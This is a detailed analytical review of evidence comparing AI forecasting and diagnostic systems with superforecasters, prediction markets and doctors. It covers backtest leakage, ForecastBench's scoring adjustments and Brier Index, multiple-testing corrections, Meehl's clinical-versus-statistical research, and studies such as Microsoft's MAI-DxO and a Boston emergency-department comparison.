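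Alur and colleagues also tried recalibrating the superforecasters' answers, but the AI system stayed ahead even with the exponent that gave the superforecasters their best score. Without recalibration, the AI system scored 0.1125, slightly worse than the superforecasters' 0.1110.

A language model reviewed 4,411 search responses for leaks and flagged 236 as suspicious. A manual check of 502 responses found real leaks in 16 of the 81 flagged responses and 9 of the 421 unflagged ones. The estimate based on these figures was that 1.65% of all responses leaked.

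The paper's estimate of the leak rate is probably too low. Flagged responses made up 16% of the hand-checked sample but only 5% of all responses, and the calculation doesn't allow for this. If 9 in every 421 unflagged responses leaked, then about 89 of the 4,175 unflagged responses leaked undetected, instead of the 26 in the paper. The overall leak rate would then be about 3%.

Three percent could matter, because a system only as good as the superforecasters would score about 0.1076 if it also knew the answers to 3% of the questions. But a leaked search result doesn't always reveal the answer, and each forecast draws on several searches, so the share of compromised questions could be higher or lower. Alur and colleagues tested the effect on a simpler version of the system. Removing every flagged forecast changed its score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and substituting a 50% forecast on every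 question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166. These checks don't account for leaks that the reviewing model missed.

Leakage could therefore explain the system's tiny lead over the superforecasters, but probably not its much larger lead over the general public, whose median forecast scored 0.1451. A system that forecast no better than the public would have needed leaked answers to roughly a quarter of the questions to gain that lead.

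In the same paper, leakage made one model falsely appear to beat the market. Alur and colleagues tested different language models in their system on 1,610 questions drawn from prediction markets. OpenAI's free model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.1076, better than every other model and better than the market price, which scored 0.1106. They then found that 17% of its news searches had leaked information about the event, affecting 57% of the questions. They called the result a "mirage" and set it aside.

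The full system, using OpenAI's o3 model, scored 0.1258 on these questions, worse than the market. A weighted average of its forecasts and the market price scored 0.106, better than either alone, so the forecasts seem to contain information that the market price didn't. The 1,610 questions came from only 322 markets, each used at five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would.

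Alur and colleagues also ran a live test in August 2025, which ruled out leakage. On the 64 markets that had closed by 26 August, their system scored 0.1002 and the market scored 0.1111. They acknowledge that 64 markets are too few to tell the two apart. No superforecasters took part, so the test supports the claim that the system can compete with a market but provides no direct evidence on whether it matches superforecasters.

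### The Financial Times and the Fed

In July 2026, the Financial Times published a backtest that compared an AI system with market prices and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve rate decisions since November 2024. The most detailed description outside the newspaper is by Good Judgment, which quotes only short phrases from the original.

By that account, the AI did about as well as the market. The newspaper concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". The system said it had relied heavily on trackers of market prices for its April 2026 forecast, and it named two of them when explaining its forecast a week before the September 2025 meeting. A system that starts from the market price can easily match the market, so the result is weak evidence that the AI could forecast the Fed's decisions without market prices.

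Good Judgment has an interest in the AI not doing better, but the newspaper's earlier counts, quoted in Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market*, also put the superforecasters ahead of the market. But the backtest could have covered only about 14 decisions, and most of those were easy to predict by the day before.

The AI made its forecasts after the decisions, whereas the superforecasters made theirs before each one. Leakage of later information would usually have helped the AI. Pages that track market prices can reveal such information because they update constantly. If the system had seen much of it, it should have beaten the market.

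### What a strict backtest can establish

Leakage usually inflates scores, so a backtest is more convincing when the AI system fails to beat the experts than when it beats them. The main exception is when developers block so many sources to prevent leakage that the system lacks news the experts had.

Backtests are also useful for comparing versions of one system. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten forecasts from their system improved its Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. Both versions used the same model and search tools, so leakage probably helped them about equally. Comparing different models is riskier, as gpt-oss-120b showed, because some find or use leaked information more readily than others.

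A strict backtest would use only questions that resolved after every model's release, and an archive of web pages saved at the time. Even the AIA Forecaster's test did not fully meet that standard, because many of its ForecastBench questions had resolved before OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. All the questions resolved after o3's stated training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a margin of at least a few months after a stated cutoff.

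Even in a backtest without leakage, a lucky gamble can score well if all the questions come from one period. Suppose the answers to 100 questions about 2025 depend on who won the 2024 US election. Each event has an 80% chance if the Republicans won and a 20% chance if they lost. A forecaster in mid-2024 who thinks the election is a coin flip should forecast 50% on every question, for a Brier score of 0.25. One who assumes a Republican win forecasts 80% and scores 0.16 if that is right and 0.52 if it isn't. The second forecaster's average of 0.34 is much worse than 0.25, but half the time that forecaster will look much better. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that one big event can't decide the ranking.

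### Backtested rankings and live rankings

The best evidence that backtests can predict live results comes from weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was about as accurate on live storms in 2025 as its backtest had suggested. Leakage is much easier to prevent in this field because forecasting centres keep archives of past atmospheric data and the news doesn't report hurricanes before they form.

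On judgmental questions, the AIA Forecaster did worse than the market in its large backtest and slightly better in its small live test, although neither difference was clearly more than luck. The backtest also understated how much the system needed news. On ForecastBench's old questions, turning off search worsened a simpler version's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1230. On the 64 live markets, it raised the full system's score from 0.1002 to 0.3609, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. The live questions closed within days, when recent news matters most, so part of the difference probably reflects the kind of question rather than leakage.

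Some systems that did well in backtests have also done well live. The company Lightning Rod trained a small model on past questions and reported that it scored better in backtests than a much larger model. Its model later reached first place on a live leaderboard for sports forecasts. Mantic uses backtests to improve its bots, which have placed well in the Metaculus Cup. These examples are all successes, and both companies have a commercial interest in publicizing them.

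Metaculus tuned a prompt to bring a model's forecasts closer to those of its human crowd. The new prompt did better than the old one by that measure but worse in a live tournament on about 350 questions, averaging 2.8 points a question against the old prompt's 4.7. The tuning used the crowd's forecasts instead of outcomes, so it wasn't strictly a backtest, but the result shows that a quick substitute for live scoring can lead to choosing the wrong prompt.

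A direct test of whether backtests predict live rankings would be fairly easy. If the makers of the bots competing on Metaculus ran them all on the same set of past questions before a season began, Metaculus could compare that ranking with the live one when the season ended.

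## ForecastBench and the 2024 human baseline

ForecastBench avoids the leakage that spoils many backtests because it contains only questions about the future. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute publishes 500 new questions, and AI developers submit their systems' probabilities. The institute's software scores the forecasts as the questions resolve and updates a public leaderboard every night.

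Half of the questions in each round are market questions, taken from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and half are dataset questions. The overall score gives the two halves equal weight. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) gives examples of both, including a market question on whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030 and a dataset question on whether the Philippines would have more riots in a 30-day period than its 30-day average over the previous year. A new system has to wait 50 days before it appears on the main leaderboard, because the institute found that it needs about that much data to estimate accuracy reliably.

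### The July 2024 round

The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, which Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *ForecastBench*. They paid 39 superforecasters at least $1,000 each, plus bonuses for accuracy, to forecast over nine days. Each superforecaster got a random 20 of 200 questions and could then answer more. The benchmark uses the median forecast for each question. An average of about eight superforecasters answered each question, with a minimum of three.

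Language models and human forecasters answered the same questions for the same date, so the comparison was matched. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. If the superforecasters and the model were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

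The institute has published no superforecaster forecasts for ForecastBench since then, so it compares every newer AI system with those from 2024. It planned a new round for autumn 2026 but had not published results by early December.

### Comparing answers to different questions

Forecasters who answer easy questions get better Brier scores, so raw scores from 2024 and 2026 are not comparable. The effect is large. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variation in performance. The institute therefore adjusts each score:

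adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions.

A market question's difficulty is the market's Brier score, calculated from its price on the day the forecasts were due. Suppose a superforecaster answered one question in 2024, an AI system answered a different one in 2026, and both events happened.

| | Superforecaster's question | AI system's question |
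|---|---|---|
| Market price | 90% | 40% |
| Forecast | 80% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Difficulty (the market's Brier score) | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Brier score minus difficulty | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Adjusted score (adding the average difficulty, 0.185) | 0.215 | 0.075 |

On raw scores, the AI system seems six times worse than the superforecaster. After the adjustment it is well ahead, because it did better than the market on its question and she did worse than the market on hers.

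But a single question mostly measures luck. If the AI system's event hadn't happened, the market's error would have been 0.16 and the system's would still have been 0.25, so the system would have been 0.09 behind. If 40% was the correct probability, the system's 50% was the worse forecast and would lose to the market by 0.01 on average over many such questions.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates every forecaster's skill and every question's difficulty at the same time. In a simplified example, an older AI model answers questions in both 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters beat it by 0.03 on the 2024 questions, and a new system beats it by 0.04 on the 2026 questions. The statistical model therefore estimates that the new system is 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question.

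This only works if the older model was equally good in both years. A model whose training data ended in 2024 becomes increasingly out of date, and if its forecasts get worse, the new questions seem harder than they are and the new system gets too much credit. To limit this error, the institute stops using models to estimate difficulty once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Linking 2024 to 2026 then requires a chain of several models. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4.5, then the best AI model on the main leaderboard, had answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so their comparison was entirely an extrapolation.

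### The Brier Index

In March 2026, the institute replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with the Brier Index, on which higher is better. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, give the formula:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

A Brier score of 0.25 becomes an index of 50, 0.09 becomes 70 and 0.04 becomes 80. A forecaster with an index of 70 has the same score as someone who always gives a 70% chance to events that happen and 30% to events that don't. The index isn't the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is always on the right side of 50%, but has an index of only 51.

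Because the index uses a square root, the same improvement in Brier score adds more points when the score is already low. An improvement of 0.02 adds 2 points from a starting score of 0.25, but 4.5 points from 0.06. When the institute switched to the index, its projected date for AI to match the superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, only because a straight trend on one scale is a curve on the other.

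Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, and readers corrected them. On a single question, the index depends on absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. The problem is small in practice because the institute averages the Brier scores of hundreds of forecasts before taking the square root. This also means the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the adjusted Brier score.

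### A human score that fell by itself

The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus, the pseudonymous analyst, traced the drop to the average difficulty used in the adjustment.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' Brier score minus the market's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
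| Average difficulty of all market questions | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003. The difference, −0.0173, stays the same. The average difficulty, which the institute adds to everyone's score, rose by 37% because the market did worse on the questions that resolved between April and August.

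Every forecaster's index falls for the same reason, so the ranking on any given day is still fair, but indexes from different days shouldn't be compared directly. The best AI entry on market questions scored 75.8 in April, and the best-known one in August scored 76.6. An entry that did as well relative to the market as April's best would have scored about 71.8 on August's scale, so the real improvement was nearly 5 points rather than 0.8.

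Percentage differences also depend on the scale. Good Judgment wrote in April that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. On the scale used in August, the difference for the same forecasts is about 33%.

### The July 2026 claim of parity

In October 2025, superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101, where lower is better. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and projected that AI would match the superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026 and overall in November 2026. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026.

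People expected AI to take longer to beat the benchmark's human score. In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought it would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from the superforecasters on the main leaderboard. The best system, from Cassi AI, generates search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. The institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

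Cassi ranked first among the AI systems but had the largest p-value, which suggests that all four entries scored slightly worse overall than the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14, which here means a gap of about 1.1 standard errors, is weak evidence of equality.

Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named AI system had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

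The institute cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical comparison with them grows less reliable over time. It added that the scores could shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with outperformance.

Others have since cited the post in support of stronger claims. In November, Alexander used it as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans, but it supports only "equal". The institute's own researchers have been more cautious. That same month, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *ForecastBench-Sim* that AI forecasters are "approaching" the best human ones.

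### Superforecasters who answered once

Good Judgment objected that the institute was comparing human forecasts collected only once with AI systems that keep improving. It also predicted that the planned autumn round would only "reset the clock".

The objection is right that the human score is imprecise. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 on 57 resolved questions, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the standard error is about 0.009. That uncertainty remains however many questions an AI system answers. A gap between an AI system and the superforecasters on market questions therefore has to be about 0.017 to be statistically significant, which is as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market. A system that simply submitted the market's price on the due date would be only just distinguishable from them.

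Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions was much smaller, at 0.0047. Treating their questions as independent, Cassi would lead by at least that much about 35% of the time if the two were equally good. So "ranked higher for the first time" is true, but it is very weak evidence of who is better.

The objection is weaker as an explanation of why AI caught up. Forecasters tend to gain most on the market when its price is near 50%, so the mix of prices in the 2024 questions could have made the superforecasters look better or worse than they are. Dominus reweighted the questions to match the whole pool, and the superforecasters' lead changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. Markets could have become harder to beat since 2024, but that would make the comparison unfair to the newer AI systems.

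Human forecasters may have improved since 2024, especially now that they can use AI. But the gap between humans and AI also nearly closed in Metaculus's live contests, where the human forecasts are up to date. Even one new superforecaster round would allow a matched comparison with current systems.

### Working alone

About halfway through the nine days, Karger and colleagues moved the superforecasters into a group stage, where they could read each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question. This contradicts Good Judgment's statement in April that they did not work in teams, and its later complaint that they worked largely alone and hardly updated is only partly right.

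The group stage was still less thorough than the service Good Judgment offers its clients. Good Judgment says that even a basic job typically involves at least 16 superforecasters per question, with colleagues assigned to challenge the forecast and updates as news arrives. ForecastBench had about half as many people per question and a few days of discussion. The result is probably a fair measure of good forecasters working together briefly, but it may understate what a professional team can do.

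Like the human forecasters, the AI systems can't update their forecasts. They submit one probability for each question and horizon, and the original rules gave them only 24 hours to do so. Continuous updating could favour either side, since a person would have to reread the news every day and a bot could do it every hour.

A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the comparison favours the humans. The reader objected to comparing a single model with the median of several superforecasters, because a median usually beats most of the individual forecasters. The criticism was fair for GPT-4.5, but it applies much less to Cassi, which combines several models' forecasts. The institute's leaderboard doesn't show whether the best AI system beats a typical superforecaster working alone, which would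 be an easier test.

### Questions that suit machines

Good Judgment objects that dataset questions reward looking up past data and calculating base rates. The institute agrees, and says market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like skill because they often involve one-off events. Its overall score still gives dataset questions half the weight.

In 2024, the superforecasters beat the best model on ForecastBench's dataset questions, with a Brier score of 0.118 against 0.138 (lower is better), so any advantage those questions gave models was not enough. Since then, developers have had two years to study the templates and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters. Good Judgment compares this to an open-book exam. It is an advantage but not cheating, because knowing that a question will come from a riot database doesn't reveal how many riots there will be.

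Base rates alone also account for much of the skill on these questions. Kevin Murphy built a baseline without AI that gives the historical base rate for each type of dataset question. On 200 such questions from late 2025, it had an index of 58.3. An earlier Cassi system scored 59.6, a difference that could easily be luck, and Murphy's AI system scored 62.7. If an AI system beats the superforecasters on such questions, it may be because people are bad at looking up and applying base rates for dozens of obscure series in a week.

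Good Judgment adds that some market questions are really dataset questions. The institute's own examples included whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment would have started with questions from real decision-makers. That is sensible for a new contest, but someone neutral would need to choose the questions, because a company that sells forecasts knows which kinds its own people are good at.

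### The price in the prompt

Like the superforecasters, AI systems on the main leaderboard see a ten-day-old market price with each market question. GPT-4.5 did little more than repeat it. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, that 26 of 122 matched exactly, and that the typical difference was half a percentage point. This gave it the best market score of any model in October 2025, ahead of several newer ones.

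Good Judgment pointed out that the institute's July post didn't mention copying and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were doing it. Dominus examined the question in an August forum post, with public code that uses the institute's published data. Readers can therefore rerun the calculations, even though they don't know who Dominus is.

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. The calculation is short because the adjustment already subtracts the market's error.

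| Forecaster | Brier score minus the market's on the due date | Adjusted score (adding 0.0769) | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price in the prompt | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |
| Copies the price on the due date | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Cassi | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |

The first row is positive because the price in the prompt is older and so less accurate. Always answering 50% scores 50, copying that price scores about 71, and the superforecasters scored about 76. Anyone who could read the prompt could therefore get about four-fifths of the superforecasters' gain over 50, and the comparison between the superforecasters and Cassi is about the remaining fifth.

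Three-quarters of the entries on the main leaderboard had indexes no higher than the 70.9 for copying the market price. Cassi's index was well above that, so it can't have just copied the same price, though its developers could have had it look up a newer one. Some anonymous entries in the top 30 had forecasts much closer to the market price, and one had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of it. This doesn't prove copying, because half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any two competent forecasters will mostly agree.

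Seeing the market price helps people as well as AI systems, and nobody knows how the superforecasters would have done without it. A company that wants a forecast on something no market covers would learn most from a comparison of superforecasters and search-equipped AI systems in which neither sees a price, but ForecastBench's market questions can't provide one.

### 527 tests at once

Several superforecasters in the institute's February survey objected to the number of AI entries. One wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance," according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

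Suppose ten AI systems are each one standard error worse than the superforecasters. Each has a 16% chance of ranking higher by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one does is 82%. Something like this happened in March 2026, when four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, as more questions resolved, three of the four had dropped below them.

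Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries in July, even though three came from one developer, Torchcast. However, all the entries are compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every AI system has an easier score to beat.

Dominus faced the same problem when testing which of 527 forecasting entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had beaten the market price. Even if none had a real advantage over the price, about 13 would seem to beat it at the usual threshold of 2.5% in each direction.

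A correction for multiple tests makes the threshold stricter to allow for this. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 5% divided by 527, or 0.000095, the second smallest below twice that, the third below three times that, and so on. Every result up to the last one that meets its threshold counts as a real difference.

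After this correction, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. Cassi came closest to being significantly better, but its p-value of 0.004 was about 40 times the corrected threshold. The superforecasters' p-value was 0.017.

The test compared entries with the market price on the due date, which no prompt contained. Dominus describes the 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but that price was older. An entry that copied the older price would be expected to lose by 0.0076. The result therefore shows that most entries failed to match an up-to-date market, which is harder than matching the price they were shown.

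The other half of the result, that nobody beat the market price, needs more care because a forecaster can have an advantage and still fail a test this strict. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because other people had named them before the analysis. This is right for the superforecasters, whom Karger and colleagues chose as the benchmark's human standard in 2024, before anyone had scored a forecast. Their p-value of 0.017 is therefore reasonable evidence that they beat the market.

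Cassi's case is different because the institute singled it out in July for ranking highest, and many of the same forecasts were probably in Dominus's August test. The correction is meant to account for picking the best of hundreds of entries. A fair test of Cassi would count only the questions it answered after July.

Other tests had similar results. Murphy compared AI systems with the market price on 200 ForecastBench market questions from late 2025. Copying the price scored an index of 81.5, and none of the systems was significantly better, including his own, which scored 83.8. (His indexes are higher than the leaderboard's because he used unadjusted scores on a different set of questions.) In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a backtest from October, six leading models with full access to search ranged from 1.8 index points below the market to 2.7 above.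 Without search, every model was worse than the market. The best AI systems now seem to be about as accurate as a market price, and it is hard to show that any is better.

### Rare events and known probabilities

ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions about the real world, where rare events provide little data and nobody ever learns the correct probability. In November 2026, Lee and colleagues at the institute introduced a companion benchmark that uses simulations instead. They run a simulated world partway, describe it to the AI model, and then replay the rest 1,000 times with different random events. The share of replays in which an event happens is its probability, so they can score a forecast without a human baseline or a market price.

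One of the simulations is Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which disasters such as fires strike at random. Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about 940 rare events whose average probability was 1.5%. Every model's average forecast was too high, ranging from 5% to 30%, though more capable models overestimated less.

A model that puts a 1.5% risk at 5% worsens its Brier score by only 0.001, so the error would barely change its ForecastBench score. An insurer who relied on that forecast would charge more than three times the right price. No people took part in the simulations, and Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible, so the results don't show whether experts would do better.

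## AI systems against doctors and other professionals

A diagnosis is also a kind of forecast, because it predicts what later tests or the course of the illness will show. Long before language models existed, psychologists compared the accuracy of professionals' judgments with that of mechanical predictions, usually made with formulas simple enough to work out on paper.

### Clinicians against formulas

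In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting something about a person from facts such as test scores and life history. Grove and Meehl describe both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, a person weighs the facts informally, sometimes after discussing them with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines them.

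When a formula predicts that a patient will relapse and a clinician predicts that he won't, someone has to decide whether to discharge him. Some clinicians thought the contest between the two methods was artificial, since a good clinician can use both. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, he argued convincingly that the problem was real and concluded that the available studies, of which there were only about 20 in 1954, strongly favoured the statistical method.

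By 2000, 136 studies had compared clinicians with mechanical methods on many kinds of prediction about health and behaviour. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) found that the mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33–47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6–16%. The two were about equal in roughly half. In a 1996 preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl estimated that clinicians won no more than 5% of comparisons.

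Formulas rarely do worse than experts, but they often only match them. Even then, the formula is the better choice in practice, because it costs almost nothing to run and gives the same answer however busy the day is. Formulas also provide a baseline for medical AI. A new system that beats doctors at predicting which patients will return to hospital within a month may do no better than a short equation would have done decades ago.

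### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one clear exception. Suppose a formula that is usually right about a man predicts that he will go to the cinema tonight, but a clinician knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula doesn't take into account. She should overrule the formula, because the injury is certain and strongly linked to staying at home.

According to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have a fact as clear as a broken leg, so they should rarely overrule a valid formula. A misleading hunch can feel just as convincing as such a fact. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and an expert overrules 20 of them. In five cases she has a clear fact, and the formula was wrong. In the other 15 she only thinks she has one, and the formula was right about 12. Her changes correct eight mistakes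 and introduce 12 new ones, so accuracy falls from 80% to 76%. If she had overruled only the five, it would have risen to 85%.

For yes-or-no predictions, overruling a system helps only when the system is wrong in more than half of the cases overruled. A hospital could easily check this by recording each time a doctor overrules a system and counting how often the doctor was right.

Language models narrow the broken-leg exception. A formula uses only the variables its designer chose, but a language model can take account of a broken leg if it is in the patient's notes. The doctor's remaining advantage is information that nobody recorded, such as how frightened or ill the patient looks. In most of the comparisons below, the doctors don't have that information either, because they are given the same written text as the AI.

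### Test sets full of sick patients

Medical comparisons usually report sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test correctly flags, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it correctly clears. Patients and doctors mostly want to know the positive predictive value, which is the chance that a person with a positive result is ill. It depends heavily on prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

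Researchers often collect about as many ill patients as healthy ones, because a random sample would contain too few ill people to measure sensitivity. Such a test set is "enriched" with disease. The following example takes its accuracy figures from *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of AI systems that look for a tear in the body's main artery on scans. In the four studies that included clinicians (13 clinicians in all), the AI had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 89%, and the clinicians had 79% and 92%. The table applies these figures to 20,000 patients, first with 50% of them ill and then with 0.5%.

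| | AI, 50% ill | Clinicians, 50% ill | AI, 0.5% ill | Clinicians, 0.5% ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 9,300 | 7,900 | 93 | 79 |
| Cases missed | 700 | 2,100 | 7 | 21 |
| False alarms | 1,100 | 800 | 2,189 | 1,592 |
| Positive predictive value | 89% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

The same AI system's positive results are correct 90% of the time in the first group and 4% of the time in the second.

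Prevalence also changes what the AI's advantage is worth. In the enriched group, it finds 1,400 more cases than the clinicians at the price of 300 more false alarms. In the other group, it finds 14 more at the price of 597, or about 43 false alarms for each extra case. That may still be a good trade for a tear that can kill within hours, but it would be a bad one for a minor condition. (The comparison is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the AI's specificity runs from 76% to 96%, and the clinicians' 92% is well inside it.)

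The calculation generously assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups. Enriched sets tend to contain textbook cases and clearly healthy people, who are easier to tell apart than the patients doctors see in practice. Doctors who suspect that half of the scans are abnormal may also call more of them abnormal than they would at work.

### What reviews of the comparisons found

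Early comparisons of AI with clinicians had other weaknesses. *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* describes a systematic review of deep-learning systems for medical imaging. Most of the studies were not randomised, had a high risk of bias and didn't follow reporting standards, so their conclusions were hard to judge.

Later reviews found some improvement. One, *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, covers cancer systems that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source, a step that many earlier studies skipped. Of its 56 studies, 40 compared the system with clinicians. The average was 12 clinicians per system, but the number ranged from one to 109, and beating one doctor is weak evidence that a system outperforms doctors in general.

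*Artificial Intelligence in Laryngeal Cancer Detection*, a meta-analysis, found that many AI systems outperformed clinicians, particularly less experienced ones. But most of the studies used no outside data, most patients were Chinese, and there was too little information on how clinicians performed with the AI's help, which is what a hospital most needs to know when deciding whether to buy such a system.

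Some recent studies describe their doctors much more fully. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), eight doctors in Warsaw, five specialists and three residents, worked through the cases in one room for about six hours while an independent observer watched. None of the doctors had worked on the system or seen the cases before. These details show readers who the AI was compared with, although eight volunteers recruited through direct contacts are a small sample of the profession.

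### Microsoft's 85% against 20%

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a widely quoted Microsoft study, reported that the company's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of difficult cases, compared with 19.9% for experienced doctors.

The system makes one language model, OpenAI's o3 in the main tests, play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the last checks for mistakes. The panel starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, which has the full case file, answers the questions and reveals a test result only if the panel orders that test. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the true one.

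The 304 cases were published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks cases for their difficulty and teaching value, and this selection by outcome creates a version of the forecaster's dilemma. A family doctor who first suspects a common illness will be right about most of her patients, but often wrong about patients whose illness was strange enough to publish. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false positives, as they acknowledge. The test therefore wouldn't show the harm done by a system that ordered a biopsy for everyone with a sore throat.

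The opponents were 21 doctors from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. All were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist, and Nori and colleagues ask whether a whole hospital team would be a fairer opponent. The doctors also couldn't use search engines, language models or any other online medical source. The rule made sense because the published answers are online, but it also meant the doctors couldn't look up guidelines as they normally would. The doctors spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

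Two other possible objections are weak. The researchers scored the AI on all 304 cases and the doctors on only the 56 most recent. But the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set, so comparing both on the same 56 cases would probably have widened the gap. Memorised answers are also unlikely to explain the result, since the journal published most of the 56 after the models' training data ended.

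The five-doctor panel added less accuracy than the headline suggests. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 got 78.6% right. Even GPT-4o, an older model, got 49.3%, more than the best of the 21 doctors (41%). The panel mainly saved money, but the 85.5% score and the savings over the doctors came from different versions. The version that scored 85.5% ordered $7,184 worth of tests per case, compared with the doctors' $2,963. The version that cost less than the doctors, at $2,396, scored 79.9%, which was still more accurate than the doctors.

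*Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reported in October that the study had passed peer review. The gap between the system and doctors may have narrowed during review. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (WFMD, 2026) gives the system's score as 83%, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) calls it more than twice as accurate as general physicians, down from more than four times in the 2025 figures.

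Either version is strong evidence that a language model can solve published medical puzzles far better than a generalist working alone from memory, but weak evidence of how it would perform in an ordinary clinic, where most patients have common conditions.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used real patients, which removes the problem of published puzzles. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors read the same notes and listed the likely diagnoses at three stages. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who had written them. The blinding worked, because the graders nearly always answered "can't tell" when asked to guess whether a list came from the model or a doctor.

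The published percentages correspond to these numbers of patients, out of 76, for whom each list included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 | 60 | 53 |

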